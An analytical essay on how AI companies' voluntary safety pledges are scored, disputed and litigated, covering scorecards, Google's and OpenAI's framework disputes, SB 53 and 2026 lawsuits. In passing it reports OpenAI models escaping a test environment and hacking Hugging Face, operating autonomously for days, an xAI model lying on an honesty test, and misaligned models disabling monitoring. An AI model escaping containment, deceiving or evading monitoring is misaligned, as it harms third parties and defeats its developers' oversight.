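The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) accepted every company claim as true and rated how completely and specifically it covered each commitment. Google therefore got two different ratings for educating the public. Its website update mentioned support for "media literacy efforts" and received a partial rating. Its letter to Warner listed election information panels and €25 million for media literacy programmes, and received full marks. Google's conduct may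 have been the same in both cases, because the ratings were based on what it reported.

The Brennan Center paid more attention to wording than most scorers do. It was more lenient where the accord introduced an action with "this might include" than where the accord committed companies to act "by sharing best practices". A reader who treats every example in a pledge as a requirement would find more breaches than the Brennan Center did.

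The label for the lowest rating in Brennan Center (2025) could mislead readers. The main article calls the rating "failure to report/no progress", the appendix calls it "Commitment not met or no information provided", and the company-by-company tables shorten that to "Commitment not met". About two thirds of these ratings went to companies that hadn't sent a report. Anthropic got one for public education because its letter to Warner covered seven commitments but left that one out. Someone who saw only the table might conclude that Anthropic had done nothing to educate voters, but the reviewers hadn't investigated whether it had.

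The Brennan Center concluded that the lack of required reporting had let many companies gain goodwill by signing without accounting for what they did afterward. The climate study found a similar pattern, but nobody measured the goodwill these companies received.

### Newer scorecards

The 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to have a policy for evaluating and managing severe risks by 10 February 2025, and this deadline made the promise easier to check. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, announced that ten of the 16 had failed to publicly fulfil every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and the best grade, Anthropic's, was a B-. The grades reflected the quality of the policies as well as whether they existed, and the person who made the tracker warned readers not to take the grades too seriously.

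A detailed policy can also earn a better score than the company deserves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews more than 100 pages of safety frameworks and takes every commitment at face value. The researchers acknowledge that this may overrate companies that promise a lot and do little. Their example is xAI, which committed in its framework to share test results but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. They also suggest that public scoring may tempt companies to make strong promises for the sake of their reputation.

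The newest large scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, under 37 indicators in six areas, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades.

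Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI came second with a score of 2.28, which is listed as a C in the table of results and a C+ in the text. Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

These grades are even less a record of kept promises than the White House scores are. They are based partly on models' results on safety tests, the treatment of whistleblowers, and lawsuits over users' deaths. Only five of the 37 indicators concern voluntary cooperation, and one of those is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company can decline to endorse that call without breaking a promise. Anyone who says that Anthropic got a C+ for keeping its word is therefore misreading the index.

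The institute reports that the index also gives companies without a safety framework a slightly higher score in that area for signing relevant commitments. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) both signed the Seoul commitments, but neither had published a framework as of June 2026. Mistral got an F in that area even with the credit for signing.

The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Journalists noticed this time, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) accurately described the commitments as "weakened or eliminated" rather than broken. The story came from an outside monitor, the kind of check Jiang and colleagues recommend for emissions targets that disappear.

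### Why vague promises are safer to make

If companies earn praise for announcing a promise and face little penalty for letting it lapse, they do best with promises that sound broad and require little. The climate study found both conditions, but it doesn't show that people misread the targets. A rating agency may understand a target perfectly well and still give a company points for having one. Jiang and colleagues also didn't test whether vague targets earned more praise than precise ones.

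The targets in that study were numerical, but many AI pledges aren't. Suppose a company promised in 2023 to cut its emissions by 25% by 2026 and to empower its trust and safety team. If it stops mentioning both promises, a researcher can still look up its emissions and calculate whether it kept the first, as Jiang and colleagues did for the disappeared targets. The second has no deadline and no number to check, so the company could point to two new employees and report success. Only three of the 88 missed numerical targets made the news, so failures to keep vague promises probably attract even less attention.

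AI companies, however, may get more scrutiny than the average firm with an emissions target. In the climate study, companies that received more press coverage on greenhouse gases met their targets more often and dropped them less often. This may be because the coverage pushed them to follow through, or because companies with good results seek publicity. But companies dropped targets more often in countries that require environmental reporting or put a price on carbon, possibly because companies under pressure would rather abandon a target than miss it. AI companies that expect outsiders to check a pledge could similarly revise it before they fail to meet it. The retreat from the pause pledges fits that explanation, though the companies gave other reasons.

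Scorecards give companies a useful incentive to disclose, because a company loses a point if it publishes nothing about its trust and safety team, whereas news coverage misses companies that stop reporting their emissions targets. Companies could make the scores more reliable by promising things that outsiders can check. Outsiders can check Anthropic's commitment to publish a risk report every three to six months much as they can check an emissions target, since they can easily tell whether a report is late.

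## Disputes in which critics held companies to a broad reading

When people read a promise more broadly than a company intended, the company has to act on their reading or explain why it won't. Some researchers think this pressure can improve companies' behaviour, which would make a gap between words and conduct useful.

### Why a gap might be useful

The argument comes from research on corporate social responsibility, not AI. "CSR as Aspirational Talk" (2013), by Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, argues that when companies announce ideals they don't yet live up to, the announcements can help bring about the change they describe. Critics usually call this hypocrisy and want companies to talk only about what they have already done.

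Suppose a clothing company promises to treat factory workers fairly but doesn't yet know how. Employees who already wanted better conditions can now quote their chief executive in meetings. Reporters have a reason to visit the factories, and managers who would rather do nothing have to justify themselves. The company may end up doing more than it planned, even if it made the promise mainly for its image.

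Other researchers describe organizations constrained by their own public statements. Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert (2012) studied the Equator Principles, voluntary rules that banks use to judge the social and environmental risks of projects such as dams. They argue that banks that adopted the rules partly for show could find it hard to back out, and that their commitment could grow over time. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig (2001) made a similar argument about the European Union. Its members had long said they stood for a united, democratic Europe, and supporters of eastern enlargement used those words to shame reluctant governments into accepting it.

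These studies cover cases in which the talk had consequences, so they don't show how often it has none. Another objection is that critics can hold a company only to words that clearly rule something out. Eric Eisenberg (1984), a communication researcher, argued that organizations often benefit from ambiguity because people with different aims can support the same statement, and leaders can later deny that they meant any particular thing. A company that promises to be "responsible" can usually find a reading of the word that it satisfies. Observers then disagree about whether the company broke its word, and the pressure on it fades.

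Three disputes over AI offer a small test of these ideas. They involve a pledge to governments, a safety framework and a usage policy.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "deploying"

On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use its new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for free, without publishing anything about its safety tests. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In the letter, which the activist group PauseAI UK (2025) published, they accused the company of failing to honour the commitments it had signed in Seoul the year before.

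Three of those commitments are relevant here. Google had agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models, including before deploying them. It had also agreed to be publicly transparent about how it did this, unless that would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information, and to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments took part in the assessments. The text doesn't define deployment or set a deadline for publication.

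Google used the first gap. According to a timeline by PauseAI, its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch in early April that the release had no model card because it was "experimental". On 16 April Google relabelled essentially the same model a "preview" and published a six-page model card. A longer report followed in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

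The parliamentarians wanted Google to define deployment as the point when the public can access a model. Their reading is better, since someone who used the model on 26 March faced the same risks whatever Google called the release. But it doesn't prove that Google broke the first commitment, which required it to assess the model before deployment but not to publish the assessment by then. Google said it had tested the model internally before release. PauseAI seems to have recognized that the case for a breach was weak, because it accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of that commitment.

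PauseAI alleged an explicit violation of the promise to explain the role of outsiders. In April, Fortune (2025) had asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and Google's spokesperson didn't answer. Later that month, Google added "third party external testers" to the model card without naming them. The words "if at all" in the promise allow a company to involve no outsiders, but it still has to say so. Google could argue that it had no deadline, though that argument became harder to defend as the months passed.

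Google eventually answered the letter through a spokesperson, who told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo safety checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". The spokesperson named three of the outside testers, but also said that the UK AI Security Institute had received the model only after its release. Someone who saw only the first statement could easily have assumed that the institute had tested the model before release.

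Google didn't promise Britain a test before launch in the Seoul text. The text mentions evaluations by governments "as appropriate" and refers to a company's home government, which for Google is presumably the American one, although Google DeepMind is based in London. Readers who believed it had may have been thinking of Sunak's testing agreement at Bletchley.

Nobody had the authority to rule on the dispute. The critics got the names of some testers and the timing of the British test, which is what Google had promised to explain, but apparently not a definition of deployment. A similar argument broke out in February 2026, when Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance, and the updated mode scored 84.6% on one reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports in *AI companies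 are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a spokesperson first said the older model's evaluations still applied, then said Google had done additional ones. Gallagher suspects that users had a new model for a week before Google announced it.

Other companies have used undefined terms in the same way. According to Nolan, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model".

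### GPT-5.3-Codex and a condition in another column

The second dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a model as having "High" cybersecurity capability. For this level, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and specifies that they are "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by switching off the software that monitors it.

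The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described a system that checked staff use of the model after the fact, and acknowledged that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. OpenAI argued that the requirement didn't apply, rather than claiming to have met it. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

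The table does mention that condition in the column explaining the risk, where OpenAI wrote that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models able to bypass its technical safeguards could undermine its ability to track all other risks. The column listing the safeguards doesn't mention autonomy.

OpenAI's best argument is that the framework requires safeguards that minimize "the associated risk", so a model that can't pose the risk doesn't need them. The table gives this argument some support, since it links each risk to its safeguards. But OpenAI put one condition in the safeguards column, "for large-scale internal deployment", and could have added a second if it had wanted one. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

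Before the dispute began, the 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarized the clause as requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, with the qualifier "probably". A careful reader had therefore reached the critics' interpretation without being certain of it. The critics' reading seems the more natural one, though the clause is not perfectly clear.

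OpenAI's interpretation also included a condition that the company couldn't properly test. It admitted that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Results from the substitutes and other tests were mixed. OpenAI described the model's results in simulated networks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", but the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of longer, multi-stage attacks.

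The company applied the High label for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model warranted it, but it treated the lack of evidence about autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have had to apply them.

### How SB 53 turns a framework into a legal duty

This might have remained an argument about OpenAI's reputation before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also prohibits them from making misleading statements about their compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

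The law lets companies write most of the safeguards themselves, and a company that breaks its own rules violates the law. A developer whose framework commits it to testing every model for a week may break the law by testing one for three days, while a rival that promised only a day of testing can do the same and comply. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, described the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

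A company can still change its framework, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The ban on misleading statements has an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. OpenAI could therefore defend its description of the safeguards by showing that it sincerely and reasonably read the clause as it did. A regulator or court would still have to decide what the clause meant to determine whether OpenAI followed the framework.

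OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied with the law. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation, and there seems to have been no public finding since. OpenAI gave the critics an explanation and promised clearer wording, but kept the model on the market.

### The "Critical" threshold

The argument about autonomy came back in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) quotes Johnston asking where the safeguards were, since the models had reportedly operated on their own for days.

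Critics also thought the models had reached the framework's top level, "Critical", at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

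The models had exploited at least one unknown flaw and broken into another company, so the critics had good reason to ask whether they met the threshold. But Johnston himself pointed out that "of all severity levels" might require a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. The second definition is easier to apply to the attack, though it leaves open what counts as a new strategy or a well-defended target. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold.

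In the same article, Nolan called the framework "a voluntary commitment by OpenAI, rather than a legal requirement". The framework began that way, but by then California had made it compulsory to follow a published framework, as Nolan had reported in February. Readers of the July article could easily have thought OpenAI's promise was less binding than it was.

In August OpenAI announced that separate evidence suggested another model, Astra, might be Critical. It listed the hack and this evidence as separate developments, so the announcement didn't settle whether the models in the hack had crossed the threshold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and stopped many tasks involving Astra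 until those tasks met stricter security rules.

However, some training of Astra continued, and OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Anyone who read "halt further development" as a promise to stop all work could call that a breach. OpenAI could answer that it had found only that Astra "may" be Critical, or that it had by then specified the necessary safeguards. The halting clause requires OpenAI to specify safeguards, but elsewhere the framework requires Critical models to have them during development.

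The pause was a real sacrifice, and it is some evidence that the framework influenced OpenAI. But the hack had happened a month earlier, and OpenAI gave both as reasons. It extended its monitoring to all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. In February, the critics had asked for stronger protection against misaligned models, but OpenAI made these changes only after the hack, so the wording alone had apparently not put enough pressure on it.

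### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's critics won more, although they relied on a usage policy, which mainly binds the customer. In 2025, employees in a group called No Azure for Apartheid demanded that the company end its contracts with the Israeli military. They and several news outlets cited Microsoft's principles on human rights and responsible AI, as well as its terms, which prohibited customers from using its cloud and AI services to harm people unlawfully.

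In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It said the defence ministry was bound by the same terms as other customers, but conceded it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

In August, the Guardian and two partner outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft responded that its terms prohibited storing data from the mass surveillance of civilians, and hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September it announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had switched off certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

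The reporters claimed that one customer was using the service in a way Microsoft's terms didn't allow, and Microsoft agreed. The protesters wanted Microsoft to stop working with the Israeli military altogether, which the terms didn't require. Microsoft kept its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity, and the protesters objected that most of the relationship was intact.

Microsoft's terms were more than public relations, because the company enforced them against a government. But it did so only after reporters had described a particular unit, service and kind of data. In May, under the same terms, the company had seen no reason to act.

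The critics won something in each dispute, although the objection predicts that vague wording would stop them. They did best where they could compare a promise with a specific fact. Google could relabel a release and OpenAI could point to a second condition, but Microsoft had already accepted that mass surveillance was against its rules, so it had little left to dispute once it had evidence of the recordings. The pattern is plausible but not established, since it rests on only three cases, chosen because they became public.

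### Which misreadings the law protects

In these disputes the companies mostly argued about what their texts meant, but under American consumer law a company's own interpretation doesn't settle that question. The Federal Trade Commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

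*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary” (2023)*, a law firm's note, argues that the FTC could bring cases against companies that falsely claim to follow the White House commitments, at least specific ones such as testing models and reporting their limitations. The FTC considers what a company implies as well as what it states, and looks at the "net impression" this gives to an ordinary consumer, "not to a contracts lawyer". It has brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programmes. The note concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements, so courts have tested the theory less than the number of cases suggests. The FTC doesn't seem to have brought a case over the White House commitments.

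Companies can answer that a vague statement is puffery, meaning praise or good intentions that no reasonable person would treat as a factual claim. "We care deeply about safety" is a likely example. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Hewlett-Packard's shareholders that the company's ethics code had misled them because its chief executive had violated it. The court considered such a code "inherently aspirational". That was a securities case, and the FTC applies different rules, but it shows that a promise stated as an ideal can be hard to enforce.

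The law protects some kinds of overreading much better than others. Suppose an AI company advertises that "independent experts test every model before you use it", but a linked page exempts models labelled "preview", which most of its customers use. A customer who believes that experts tested her preview model has misread the full text, but she still has a good case because the company's headline created the mistake and most people wouldn't look for the exception.

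A critic has a much weaker case if the company wrote only that it "supports rigorous testing" and she assumed this meant testing by outside experts. Her case is weaker still if she got the idea from a minister's speech or a newspaper, because a company isn't usually responsible for a claim it neither made nor repeated. She also has little ground for complaint if she believed a promise would last forever, but the company meant it at the time and changed it openly, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge.

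Consumer law is also harder to apply when the people concerned aren't customers. The British parliamentarians were concerned about public safety rather than their own choice of chatbot. If few customers have heard of a safety framework, a company can argue that the framework didn't affect their choices. California law may reach further. In 2002 the state's supreme court allowed a case to proceed over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, even though the statements weren't ordinary shoe advertisements. Nike settled, so no court decided whether it had misled anyone.

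### Whether the 2026 lawsuits rely on promises

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public it had appropriate safeguards and said its experimental tests took place "under strict control and with constant oversight". The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, calls these statements misleading and says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

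These are mostly factual claims about what OpenAI was already doing, such as monitoring its tests, so they are harder to dismiss as puffery than a promise to be responsible. In its August account, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring hadn't covered every training run in which models used tools, which may help the state. But a court would have to compare that with the exact wording of OpenAI's earlier claims. If the company had claimed only to monitor its riskiest work, people who thought it monitored everything had read too much into the claim.

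The suit doesn't depend entirely on those statements, because Bonta also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, which the state could try to prove even if the company had promised nothing. The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53, so the suit doesn't obviously test the duty to follow a framework. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. The company also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack.

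Four nonprofits had filed a different kind of suit four days earlier, asking a court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups rely on the unfair competition law and call several practices unlawful in themselves, including developing superintelligence. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. The nonprofits seem to rely more on these admissions of danger than on any claim that the companies broke their promises.

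An earlier state lawsuit, which Florida filed against OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, may rely more directly on a voluntary promise. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* counts ten claims in the complaint, including four of deceptive and unfair practices and one of fraudulent misrepresentation. Tokenfeed's *Florida sues OpenAI for building something that works too well* reports an allegation that OpenAI gave safety 1 to 2% of its computing power "instead of the promised 20 percent". If Florida put it that way, then like the senators in 2024 it left out that the promise covered only compute OpenAI had already secured, and OpenAI's lawyers would surely point this out.

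All of these were still allegations when the suits were filed.

### When companies promise less

A company that loses an argument over a broad reading can change either its behaviour or the text. OpenAI decided to change the text of the disputed cybersecurity clause, announcing that future versions would make the autonomy condition explicit. The change may help readers, who would know what the company had committed to and could object before a release. It would also narrow a requirement that many people thought applied to every High model.

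Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, reports that xAI committed in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Because the limit was a number, anyone could see the conflict, which helps accountability but gives other companies a reason not to publish numerical limits.

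Joint promises by companies can also lead to lawsuits. In September 2026, subscribers accused Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown in AI development, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argued that the slowdown had reduced the value of their subscriptions. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that asking the government for rules is safer than promising restraint alongside competitors.

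SB 53 limits how far companies can retreat, since it requires large developers to publish some kind of framework. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company that Gallagher says is valued at $730 billion. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their most detailed promises out of the framework.

According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect, and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher says the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The reason for the split may be innocent, since a company trying ambitious safety measures might not want every failed experiment to break the law. But a critic who accuses Anthropic of violating SB 53 by departing from its Responsible Scaling Policy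 may now be citing the wrong document, though Anthropic could still face a deception claim if it falsely told customers that it had followed the policy.
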